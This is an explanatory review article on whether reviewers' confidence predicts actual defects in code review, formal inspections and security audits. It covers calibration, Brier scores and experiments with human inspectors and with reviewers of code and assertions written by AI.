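# Does reviewer confidence predict actual defects in code review and security audits?

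## What it means for a reviewer's confidence to predict defects

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the product. Software inspections and security audits are more formal practices. In all three, people look for defects (faults in code or a design that can make the system behave wrongly) and tell others whether the software is good enough. How sure they sound can determine whether a team releases the software or keeps testing it. Researchers have asked since at least the 1980s whether that confidence is closely related to the defects actually present, and the answer depends largely on what the reviewer was sure of.

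### Review, inspection and audit

In everyday code review, a programmer submits a change, one or more colleagues read it and comment, and the programmer revises it until a colleague approves. The review produces an approval and a set of comments. Google tells its reviewers to favour approving a changelist (CL), its name for a proposed change, once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, "even if the CL isn't perfect" (quoted in Willison, 2019). A reviewer who follows that rule can approve a change while knowing that it has faults.

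Formal software inspection, which Michael Fagan developed in the mid-1970s, is stricter. Several trained people read the same document, log the defects they each find, and meet to agree on a list. The document can be code, but the NASA standard on formal inspections (Wetherholt, 2018) also covers plans and manuals. The document's author then corrects the listed defects and, under the procedure in NASA's software engineering handbook, confirms with the moderator that every correction is in place. An inspection therefore produces a defect list, usually some data on effort, and a decision to pass the document or inspect it again. The effort data matter because, according to NASA, an inspection on which people spent very little effort is very unlikely to have found most of the defects.

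Security auditors look for vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker can use. They are usually specialists from outside the organisation that wrote the software, and they work within an agreed scope and a limited number of days. Their report lists each finding with its severity and, usually, a suggested repair. Some audits also end in a sign-off, a formal statement by a named person or body that the system is acceptable for release or use.

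### Three things a reviewer can be sure of

A reviewer who says "90%" after reading the code could mean that there is a 90% chance that a reported problem is real (a judgement about a finding), that the review has found 90% of the defects (a judgement about coverage), or that there is a 90% chance that no serious defect remains (a judgement about soundness).

Each of these has to be checked against a different fact. To check a finding, someone only has to see whether the program misbehaves as reported. Checking coverage requires the total number of defects, including the ones nobody reported. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) give an example in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*. An inspector who has found 15 defects and believes that these are 75% of the total is estimating that there are 20, with 5 still in the document.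 Checking soundness requires knowing whether any of those 5 is serious, which the inspector may not know even if the 75% is exactly right.

People can be good at one of these judgements and poor at another. The 30 professional developers whom El Emam and colleagues studied reported very few false positives. Yet according to a literature review they cite, inspections find on average only 57% of the defects in code and design documents. The two results come from different groups of inspectors, but they are compatible. A reviewer would therefore be wrong to conclude that few defects remain because everything they flagged was real.

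A more recent experiment shows a similar split within one group of people. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks a stated rule. Language models had written the assertions, and the researchers had established beforehand which ones were wrong. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing, and they reported confidence of roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases. They did somewhat better when they rated how completely an assertion captured what the function does. Those ratings correlated weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch.

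Soundness may be the hardest of the three to judge. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent sometimes delivered a hidden defect that passed the checks provided with the task. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements. In 43 tasks with a usable rating, they failed to fix the hidden defect, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence 4 or 5.

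Many studies don't specify which judgement they measured. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers rated their confidence in the review they had submitted from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 3.5 to 3.8 depending on how much automated help they had. A 4 might mean that the comments were right, that the reviewer had missed little, or that the code was now safe. Researchers have to choose one of these meanings before they can check the score against defects.

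### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Once the judgement is clear, confidence can be right or wrong in two separate ways. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a judge as calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true statements among those given a certain probability equals that probability. Of the statements a calibrated reviewer makes at 80%, 80% prove true. If only 70% do, the reviewer is overconfident, and if 95% do, underconfident. A single wrong statement made at 70% doesn't show that a reviewer is miscalibrated, since a reviewer who says 70% expects to be wrong three times in ten.

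Discrimination is the degree to which a reviewer is more confident when right than when wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, stress that it is independent of the general level of confidence, since a person can feel very sure of every answer, right or wrong. They recommend measures that don't shift when someone uses the top of the scale more. One of these, the area under the type 2 ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right judgement carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination. They also warn that the value tends to rise when the task gets easier, which makes it hard to compare an experiment full of obvious bugs with one full of subtle ones.

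The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the reviewer gave to case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

Suppose a reviewer approves ten changes, of which seven prove clean and three defective. If the reviewer gave each change a 0.9 probability of being clean, the penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each clean change and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each defective one. The total is 2.50, so the score, which is the average penalty, is 0.25. Saying 0.5 every time would also score 0.25, so the reviewer's higher confidence did not improve the score.

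If seven of ten changes are clean, a reviewer who gives every change a 0.7 chance of being clean is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). But those ratings don't help a colleague with time to recheck only three changes decide which to pick. A reviewer who gives each clean change 0.95 and each of the others 0.3 shows the colleague which three to recheck, and scores about 0.03.

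Lichtenstein and colleagues describe the meteorologist Allan Murphy's method of splitting the score, which shows where the difference comes from. The score equals the uncertainty in the cases, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution, which is how far the reviewer sorted the cases into groups with different outcomes. The uncertainty here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, regardless of the reviewer's stated confidence.

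| Stated probability that a change is clean | Calibration penalty | Resolution credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 for the clean ones, 0.3 for the others | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The reviewer with the best score is not the best calibrated. Every change they rated 0.95 was clean and every change they rated 0.3 had a defect, so 0.95 was a little too low and 0.3 a little too high.

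The score comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) uses almost the same example, in which it rains on 3 occasions out of 10 and a forecaster says 0.3 each time. That forecaster scores 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, and 0.21 on the modern scale, which runs from 0 to 1. As Brier intended, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe.

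The Brier score is easy to misread. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) points out that a low score does not establish good calibration and that scores from different sets of cases can't safely be compared. If nine changes in ten are clean, a reviewer who says 0.9 every time scores 0.09, which looks far better than 0.21 but reflects no more ability to tell good changes from bad. The problem is worse when failures are rare. If 99 releases in 100 are free of serious defects, saying "certain" every time scores 0.0100 and saying 0.99 every time scores 0.0099, so the score hardly separates a reckless reviewer from a careful one. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of a forecast that is accurate but of little use.

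*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists have called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when an inspector believes they found 15 of 20 defects but found 10. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high relative to others, as when an inspector thinks they did best on the team but half the team found more defects. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, as when an inspector gives ranges that should contain the true number of remaining defects 90% of the time but contain it half the time. These errors don't always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own results and still rank themselves below others, so a reviewer who is modest relative to colleagues may still overestimate how well their review went.

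### Between people and within one person

A manager choosing whose approval to rely on wants to know whether more confident reviewers are better reviewers, which is a between-person question. A reviewer wondering whether to reread a file has a within-person question about whether they do better on the reviews they feel surer about.

Confidence can be informative within each reviewer but misleading when ratings from different reviewers are pooled. A cautious expert might rate their confidence 2 or 3 on every review and catch most defects, while a confident novice always gives a 4 or 5 and catches few. If each gives the higher of their two ratings when they review better, confidence is informative within each person. But in the pooled ratings, high confidence appears to go with poor reviewing. Lichtenstein and colleagues call calibration essentially a property of single individuals for this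 sort of reason, though they concede that researchers often have to group people to get enough data.

Dissanayake and colleagues found this pattern when they asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. Participants who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not reliably spend longer or run more tests than those who gave lower ratings. But when a participant rated their work on a task as more thorough than was usual for them, they had generally spent longer on it and tested more. Sixteen participants, a small sample, caught one hidden defect and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves on average 0.93 points more thorough for the one they caught. The confidence question in the same experiment was far less informative. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 where participants had resolved the hidden defect and 4.12 where they had not.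 Asking reviewers what they did may therefore be more useful than asking how confident they are.

### How anyone knows what the true defects were

All of these measures need an outcome, y, which records whether the defect was there. For rain forecasts, y can come from rain gauges. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes that forecasters mostly ignore errors in their observations, which is reasonable when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecast. Errors in software defect records are harder to ignore, because they are mostly defects that nobody has noticed, which are what the reviewer's confidence was about.

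One solution is seeding, in which researchers plant known defects and count how many the reviewers miss. The list of known defects can still be incomplete. El Emam and colleagues had the code's author, or another very experienced developer, insert faults typical of those that testing usually finds. The inspectors also reported some real defects that nobody had planted, so the researchers added these to the list and rescored all the reports. Seeded defects may also differ from natural ones, and a reviewer's record on them applies to natural defects only to the extent that the two are similar.

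Repeat inspection does not require artificial faults. A second reviewer or team reads the same material, and a method called capture-recapture estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between the two sets of findings. Researchers at Bell Labs were the first to apply it to inspections of requirements and designs, but El Emam and colleagues point out that the true number of defects was unknown, so no one could tell how accurate the estimates were.

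The remaining method is to wait for users to report bugs, developers to fix them, and researchers or attackers to find vulnerabilities. This uses real software with real stakes, and a defect that surfaces after a confident approval is solid evidence against that approval. Finding no defect is much weaker evidence in its favour, and means little without knowing how hard people looked. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all audited systems contain a serious vulnerability, and that an existing one has a 20% chance of being found within a year. If none is found in that year, the probability that a given system has one falls from 50% to about 44%. If the chance of discovery were 90%, the probability would fall to about 9%.

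Hidden defects also make the reviewer's score look better than it is. If two of the seven "clean" changes in the earlier example of ten approved changes contain faults that no one has found yet, the reviewer who said 0.95 for those seven appears to score 0.03, but the true score is 0.21. Confidence may also affect how many defects are found. If a team tests less after a confident approval, it will find fewer defects in the code the reviewer was sure about, and confidence will seem to predict soundness when it has only reduced testing.

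Controlled experiments on inspection, code review and security review mostly use defects that the experimenters planted or already knew about. This lets experimenters count the defects that reviewers missed, but the results depend on which defects they chose. Studies of project records use bugs that developers later reported or fixed. Studies that compare audits and certificates with later events use vulnerabilities that somebody found and disclosed, so they are much better at revealing misplaced confidence than at confirming justified confidence.

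## Inspectors who estimated how many defects they had found

The best evidence that reviewers can partly judge their own performance comes from experiments on coverage, the percentage of a program's defects that a reviewer finds. Participants search a program for defects and estimate their coverage, and researchers check the estimate against a list of known defects. Two experiments with professional programmers gave encouraging results, although both look weaker after a close reading of the numbers.

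### Estimated and actual shares

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared code reading with two kinds of testing. Their participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals who wrote satellite ground software at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. Each person used a different method on each of three small programs. Only the professionals estimated their own success. Their three programs contained 28 known faults, at least 19 of which the original programmers had made by accident.

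At the end of each session, the professionals estimated what percentage of the program's faults they had found. Across all three methods, the correlation between this estimate and the true percentage was 0.57 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none). It was 0.79 for code reading and 0.57 for structural testing, in which the tester reads the code and devises inputs that run every statement. Functional testing, in which the tester works from the specification without seeing the code, showed no significant correlation.

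The report's abstract lists the accuracy of these estimates among seven main findings. The abstract of the journal version, *Comparing The Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987), lists only the other six.

On average, these professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found 50%. A correlation can be high even if everyone overestimates, and their estimates were much better at separating good sessions from bad ones than at giving the right percentage.

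The published averages and spreads make it possible to work out roughly what an estimate was worth. The best-fitting straight line is:

expected share found = 49.8 + 0.65 × (estimated share − 75.1)

Inspectors who estimated that they had found all the defects had found about 66% on average, and those who estimated half had found about a third. A manager could therefore have multiplied any estimate by two-thirds and been about right on average, but would still have been wrong about many individual sessions, because the true shares varied around these averages with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

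### What code readers do differently

The code readers used a method called stepwise abstraction. The reader identifies the smallest self-contained pieces of the program, works out what each one does, and combines these descriptions into larger ones until they cover the whole program. The reader then compares the result with the specification.

One of the programs managed short lists of numbers, and its specification called for a routine to reverse a list. The routine copied the last number into the first position, the second-to-last into the second, and so on until it reached the middle. It never copied the numbers at the front to the back, so the list 1, 2, 3 became 3, 2, 3. A reader who writes down what the routine does should notice this.

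A functional tester could easily catch that fault by reversing a list, but other faults can stay hidden during testing. Another of the programs, which maintained a database of references, used the key ZZZ internally to mark the end of its input, so it ignored any valid record with that key. Someone reading the code can see the marker, but a functional tester would find the fault only by trying ZZZ.

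Readers may have judged their own coverage better because they had to account for every piece of the program, so they could remember which pieces they hadn't understood. The professionals' test inputs, by contrast, exposed only 62% of the faults, and the testers noticed about 70% of those. A tester has no direct way of knowing about the 38% that the inputs didn't expose. The tests ran 97% of the programs' statements on average, but the percentage of statements run had no correlation with the number of faults found.

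Basili and Selby did not test this explanation, and others are possible. For example, the number of faults found varied less among functional testers than among code readers, and a narrow range of results tends to lower a correlation regardless of how well people judge their own performance.

The estimates might also have followed the number of faults people found. Each program had between 7 and 12 faults, so finding more of them nearly always meant finding a larger share. Readers who gave higher estimates when they found more faults could therefore produce a strong correlation without having any idea what they had missed. Basili and Selby do not report whether the estimates predicted the true share better than the raw count did, which would be needed to rule this out.

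### Thirty developers at Bosch Telecom

Encouraged by the code readers' correlation of 0.79, which Selby also reported in a 1985 doctoral thesis, El Emam and colleagues asked whether a company could use such estimates to decide when to inspect code again. They studied 30 developers at Bosch Telecom, ten in each of three training sessions. Each session used a different module of C code from a running product, between 375 and 666 lines long, with 8, 10 or 11 known defects. The developers worked alone with a one-page checklist of 27 questions, logged the defects they found, and then estimated what percentage of the module's defects they had found.

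The estimate of the total follows by division:

estimated total = defects found ÷ estimated share found

This is how 15 defects at 75% became 20 in the earlier example. The researchers then calculated the relative error, which is the estimated total minus the true total, divided by the true total. A negative error means the inspector underestimated the total number of defects and so overestimated their own coverage.

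The median relative error was zero. A quarter of the developers had errors of −25% or below, and a quarter had errors of +21% or above. One developer, who usually worked on a different platform, gave a very low estimate of their own coverage and so greatly overestimated the total.

An error of 25% sounds tolerable, but it applies to the total. A manager deciding whether to release the code cares more about the defects that remain, and the error there can be much larger. Suppose an inspector has found 6 of 10 defects:

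| Relative error in the total | Inspector's estimate of the share found | Implied total | Implied number remaining (true number: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25% | 80% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 60% | 10 | 4 |
| +21% | about 50% | 12.1 | 6.1 |

Half of the developers had errors at least as large as those in the top and bottom rows. The median error was zero because overestimates and underestimates balanced out across the group, so a manager who has only one inspector's estimate may still have one that is far off.

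The choice of modules may also partly explain the balance. An inspector who ignored the code and guessed ten defects for every module would have relative errors of 0, +25% and −9% on the modules with 10, 8 and 11 defects. Thirty such inspectors, ten per module, would have a median error of zero and a narrower spread than the real developers had. The developers didn't know that ten was a good guess, but if a constant guess can do this well, the experiment can't show that inspectors are able to tell a module with few defects from one with many. Testing that would have required modules with more varied defect counts, say 2, 10 and 40.

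The median of zero is also hard to reconcile with the NASA results, although El Emam and colleagues describe the two as consistent. If you put the NASA averages into their formula, a person who found 50% of the faults and claimed 75% would estimate only two-thirds of the true total, a relative error of about −33%. The checklist may have made the Bosch developers more realistic, or the NASA testers may have been more overconfident than the NASA code readers, who found about 60% of the faults. Basili and Selby give the average estimate only for the three methods together, so there is no way to check the second explanation.

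The more experienced Bosch developers were not noticeably more accurate. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between relative error and self-rated experience in C or in the type of software, but with only 30 people, they could easily have missed a weak one.

### Using the estimate to decide on a second inspection

Bosch Telecom, like many companies, rarely inspected the same code twice. El Emam and colleagues therefore compared the estimates with a policy of never reinspecting. They set either a maximum number of defects per thousand lines that could remain after the inspection or a minimum share of defects that the inspection had to find. For each threshold, they counted how often an inspector's estimate led to the same decision about reinspection as the true number of defects would have. They repeated this for imaginary teams in which the other members found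 none, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the defects the inspector had missed.

The estimates did far better than the other policy when the limits were strict, and about equally well when they were lenient, since nearly all the code then deserved to pass. The estimates almost never did worse, so the researchers recommend them as a cheap starting point for companies that have nothing more objective.

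Never reinspecting is an easy policy to beat when standards are strict. If the limit is so strict that only 1 of 30 inspections should pass, never reinspecting gives the right decision once. Inspectors' estimates that give the right decision 24 times would be 24 times as accurate, but always reinspecting would be right 29 times without any estimates. The researchers did not compare the estimates with that policy. The estimates would be most useful at intermediate limits, where some of the code should pass and some should not, and there the advantage over both simple policies could be much smaller.

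Self-assessment is probably harder in ordinary code review than it was in the experiment. The developers in the experiment were doing a defect-finding exercise, so they had good reason to expect defects, whereas a reviewer at work may be looking at a change that has none. The formula is also useless to a reviewer who finds nothing, because it gives a total of zero whether the reviewer estimates having found 60% of the defects or 10%. Yet that is when a team most wants to know whether the code is clean or the reviewer missed something.

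The formula also gives trivial and critical defects equal weight. No deadline at Bosch depended on the estimates, but El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that a team under pressure to finish might exaggerate its coverage. They suggest holding estimators accountable for the quality of the code, citing a study in which accountability was associated with more accurate cost estimates.

### Combining several people's estimates

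If individual estimates scatter widely around the right answer, averaging them should help. *Using inspection data for defect estimation* (Biffl, 2000) proposed calculating a team's estimate from those of its members. *Investigating the accuracy of defect estimation models for individuals and teams* (Biffl, Halling and Köszegi, 2003) tested this at a university, where 177 inspectors in 30 teams looked for defects in a software requirements document. The team estimates were more accurate and less variable than the individual ones. They also outperformed one of the best objective methods (the best known of these is capture-recapture). Because this is a more demanding comparison than never reinspecting, it is probably the strongest result in favour of asking inspectors what they think.

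Biffl and colleagues found that the reading technique, which directs an inspector's attention to particular parts of the document, also considerably affected the accuracy of the estimates. Together with the differences between methods at NASA, this suggests that how well reviewers judge their own work depends partly on the procedure they follow, not only on personal traits.

Averaging several people's estimates reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. In the NASA data, estimates exceeded the truth by 25 percentage points on average, and the individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 24 points. If six such people made independent errors about the same program, averaging their estimates would cut the standard deviation to about 10 points, but the average overestimate would still be 25 points.

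Spreadsheet research suggests that inspectors are overconfident too. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Alone, they found 63% of the errors on average and were overconfident about how they had done. The groups reached 83% by pooling their members' findings. No group discovered a new error in its meeting, and one group lost an error that a member had found alone.

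Panko (2007) reports in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that the gain came from the errors that individuals had the most trouble finding. An inspector working alone is unlikely to allow for these errors because they are hard to notice. Comparing findings may therefore improve an inspector's estimate more than thinking harder about it would. Panko also describes an experiment on program code in which individuals found only 23% of the seeded errors, while the average team of three found 44%. Inspectors who usually find 60% of errors and assume they have done so again could be badly wrong on unfamiliar material.

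### Knowing which method worked

The NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation programmers misjudged which method found the most faults, even though their estimates of coverage correlated well with their actual coverage. They preferred functional testing because they felt it was the most effective, but they found more faults by reading code.

*On (Mis)perceptions of testing effectiveness* (Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of final-year computer science students in Madrid. Each student used code reading by stepwise abstraction, a form of functional testing and a form of structural testing on three C programs of a little over 200 lines. The researchers had put seven faults in each program and made sure that each method could reveal all of them. Afterwards, 23 students said which method they thought had found them the most defects.

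Eleven of the 23 students chose wrongly. On average, the method they chose had found 31 percentage points fewer of the faults than their best one. The researchers measured agreement between belief and reality with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people do no better than chance and 1 when they are always right. It was 0.25 overall and highest for code reading, at 0.40, but with so few students, the range of uncertainty included zero in both cases. Vegas and colleagues later repeated the study with other students and again found their beliefs unreliable. The students' answers seemed to reflect how well they thought they had applied each method.

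This doesn't flatly contradict the earlier experiments. Twelve students chose correctly, compared with about eight expected by chance, so their beliefs may have carried some information. The students were also at a disadvantage with the two testing methods, because they wrote their own test cases but ran a set that the researchers supplied, and so never saw what their own tests would have revealed. When they read code, they listed the faults they found and could remember how long the list was. Vegas and colleagues suggest that this is why code reading came out best. This explanation fits the suspicion that the NASA readers also based their estimates largely on the number of faults they had found.

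### From coverage to soundness

A reviewer can estimate coverage fairly well and still be very wrong about whether the work is free of errors. If an inspector has a 63% chance of catching each of eight errors, the average in the spreadsheet inspection, and catches each one independently, the probability of catching all eight is 0.63⁸, or about 2.5%. An inspector who believes the chance of catching each error is 90% will put that probability at 43%, which is about seventeen times too high, although their estimate of coverage is less than one and a half times the true figure.

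People do seem to make errors this large when judging whether work is sound. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) describes a study in which 80 business students, working alone or in groups of three, built a two-year income statement from a written description and then estimated the probability that they had made an error. The task had a known correct answer. Those who worked alone put the probability at 18% on average, and 86% of them had made an error. The groups put it at 13%, and 27% of them had made one. The groups were slightly more confident than the people who worked alone, and their estimates were closer to the truth because they made fewer errors. When Panko showed one class the results and asked which of the students who had worked alone thought their own answer was right, well over half raised their hands.

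These students were judging their own spreadsheets, and an outside inspector might be less attached to the work. Without a list of findings, the students also had almost no evidence about how well they had checked, whereas an inspector who has just found six defects has some. A reviewer who approves a change without comment has no findings either, and so is more like Panko's students than like the developers at Bosch.

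Practice alone may not fix this. Panko cites research in which blackjack dealers, who have no reason to analyse each hand, were no better calibrated about blackjack than lay people, while expert bridge players, who study how each hand went, were well calibrated. This could explain why the more experienced Bosch developers did no better than their colleagues, since developers can read code for years without learning how many defects they missed. To try to reduce overconfidence and errors, Panko ran a second experiment in which some students were told beforehand what percentage of earlier participants had made errors on the same task, but the warning had only a modest effect.

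## Confidence ratings in code review experiments

Code reviewers decide whether a change is good enough to approve, which is more like judging whether it is sound than estimating what share of its defects they have found. They seldom make such estimates. Few experiments compare reviewers' confidence in their approval decisions with known defects. In two from 2026 that did, people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

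### Hidden defects and confident approvals

In the more realistic of the two experiments, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each. In each task, the participant asked a coding agent to write one function, and the researchers controlled what the agent delivered. Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The other two passed the supplied checks but had a hidden defect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, they could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

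Participants repaired the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the other 43. Even if they also gave a 4 or 5 to all 28 repaired programs, more than half of their high ratings (34 of 62) were for programs that still had the defect.

The participants completed the tasks in two rounds of three. In both rounds, average confidence was slightly higher for repaired programs than for faulty ones (4.22 against 3.94 in the second round). Confidence may therefore be weakly related to whether a program is faulty, but 71 ratings are too few to detect such a small effect reliably. Even if the effect is real, a gap of about 0.2 points would be little help in deciding which programs to recheck.

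Confidence also varied much less between tasks than success did:

| Function | Hidden defect | Repaired | Mean confidence | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who attend several classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
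| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

Participants were most confident about the charges, which they got right most often. But they were more confident about the class times, which one in twelve got right, than about the tags, which half got right.

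Less experienced participants repaired fewer of the hidden defects but were not correspondingly less confident. Beginners repaired 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants the results for their three programs. The repair rate then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35, while average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence that the feedback improved calibration, though strictly speaking a rating of 4 can't be calibrated, because it isn't a probability. Participants did become less overconfident in the sense that they repaired more programs at about the same level of confidence. But their confidence still differed little between sound and faulty programs.

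### What the checks could reveal

Participants relied on the supplied checks alone in only 6 of the 43 cases where they failed to find or repair the defect. In 23, they made a general check, such as rerunning the example from the task or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 5, they tested for a plausible problem other than the one in the program. In another 5, their own test exposed the defect but they didn't recognise it. In the remaining 4, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

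The function that totalled charges should have subtracted refunds but ignored them. A participant who tested it with a cancelled charge, a sensible check, would get the right answer and might be falsely reassured. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

A clean result is little evidence that code is free of defects unless the search would probably have found one. The same applies to audited systems in which nobody has yet found a vulnerability. A weak test can take as much effort as a strong one, and it looks just as reassuring when it passes.

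This may be why people can answer "how much did I check?" better than "is it right?" They can remember what they checked, but to judge whether it is right, they need to know what their tests would have missed. For example, someone who hasn't thought about refunds doesn't know that their tests left them out.

### Thoroughness and time

Participants' average rating of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work was 4.14 when they caught the hidden defect and 3.49 when they missed it. This 0.65-point gap is about three times the gap in confidence. It also appeared when the researchers compared the defect each person caught with the one they missed. Time on the task differed even more clearly, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

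However, both measures are less reliable than they look, because finding a defect could have raised them. Participants rated their thoroughness after the task, when they already knew whether they had found anything, and a successful search could seem more thorough in hindsight. Repairing a defect and testing the repair also takes time, which probably accounts for some of the five extra minutes.

Kaufman and Murali's experiment avoids part of this problem because their programmers only judged assertions and never repaired them. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they recognised and 97 seconds on those they wrongly accepted. On correct assertions, they took about the same time whether they judged rightly (103 seconds) or wrongly (108 seconds). Programmers therefore seem to spend longer on the errors they catch even when there is nothing to repair, but only about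 a quarter longer, compared with nearly twice as long in the coding-agent experiment. Even this difference might partly reflect the time people take to confirm a suspicion, since ten other programmers who thought aloud while judging assertions often worked out a failing example only after they had begun to suspect an error.

The time people spend on a program is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Participants in the coding-agent experiment spent almost nine minutes on the overlapping class times task and nearly all failed, while most succeeded at the charges task in about six minutes. A team could treat an unusually quick approval as a reason for a second look, but a long review is not good evidence that the code is correct.

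Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded typing, eye movements and heart rate. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing in tasks where they repaired the defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they did not. They may have been reading or thinking during that time. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of task.

Careful checking may also fade quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a program that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers regard the finding as suggestive.

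It is unclear how far these results apply to experienced reviewers at work. Twenty-three of the 36 participants rated their Python as intermediate and only seven as advanced. They worked on single functions with planted defects, and one said they made less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Reviewers who know a codebase well and will have to maintain it might do better, though in a large codebase they would also have more places to look for defects. The overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

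### Confidence without better judgement

Kaufman and Murali have stronger evidence on whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because they collected about 720 separate judgements. Programmers' confidence was roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, and it had no significant relationship with whether they judged the assertions correctly. About two-thirds of the programmers were professional developers. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

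One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, without repeats. Its incorrect assertion looked plausible but rejected some correct results when an element appeared twice in the first list. Of the programmers who saw this function, 92% recognised that the correct assertion was correct, but only 10% recognised that the other was incorrect.

Some assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, average confidence was 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment. The programmers were right 54% of the time with these incomplete comments and 63% with none. The researchers call this drop anecdotal, although accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. An explanation can therefore make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate, which matters because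 code from language models now routinely comes with explanations.

In the think-aloud sessions, participants relied at least partly on a feeling that an assertion was right or wrong in 12 of 50 judgements. Seven of those 12 judgements were mistaken, compared with four of the other 38. The researchers had deliberately included some of the most misleading functions, so the error rates would probably be lower on ordinary code.

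### Professional reviewers with automated help

An earlier experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, is closer to ordinary code review. Its 29 participants had an average of 11 years of programming experience, and all but one were working as professional developers. They completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs (75 to 528 lines) into which the researchers had inserted 48 issues. Some were functional defects, such as using base 8 where the program needed base 16. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, so a reviewer who found an issue had not necessarily found a bug.

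The reviewers worked in three conditions. In the first, they had no existing review to start from. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4 at the time). In the third, they started from a review that listed every issue inserted into the code. The researchers had written this third review themselves, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the reviewers that it was generated automatically.

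| Starting point | Median share of inserted issues in the final review | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 3.7 |
| Complete review | 100% | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the inserted issues on average, and reviewers who started from them found few of the others. These reviewers reported more issues than those who started from nothing (11.8 on average, against 7.7), but the additional issues were mostly minor, and they saved no time. A current model would probably catch more of the inserted issues, but the complete review already simulated a tool that misses nothing.

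The differences in confidence were not statistically significant. Reviewers who reported every inserted issue were hardly more confident than those who reported half, which is indirect evidence that confidence is a poor guide to coverage. In the 48 reviews where reviewers didn't have the complete list, they found all the inserted issues only 12 times. But the researchers tested only whether confidence varied with the starting point, not whether more confident reviewers found more issues, so the experiment can't show whether confidence predicts detection within any condition.

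In the published regression results, reviewers' confidence was about a quarter of a point higher for each additional decade of programming experience. There was no sign that more experienced reviewers were better at finding the inserted issues, so a manager who trusts senior reviewers' confidence could be relying only on their seniority.

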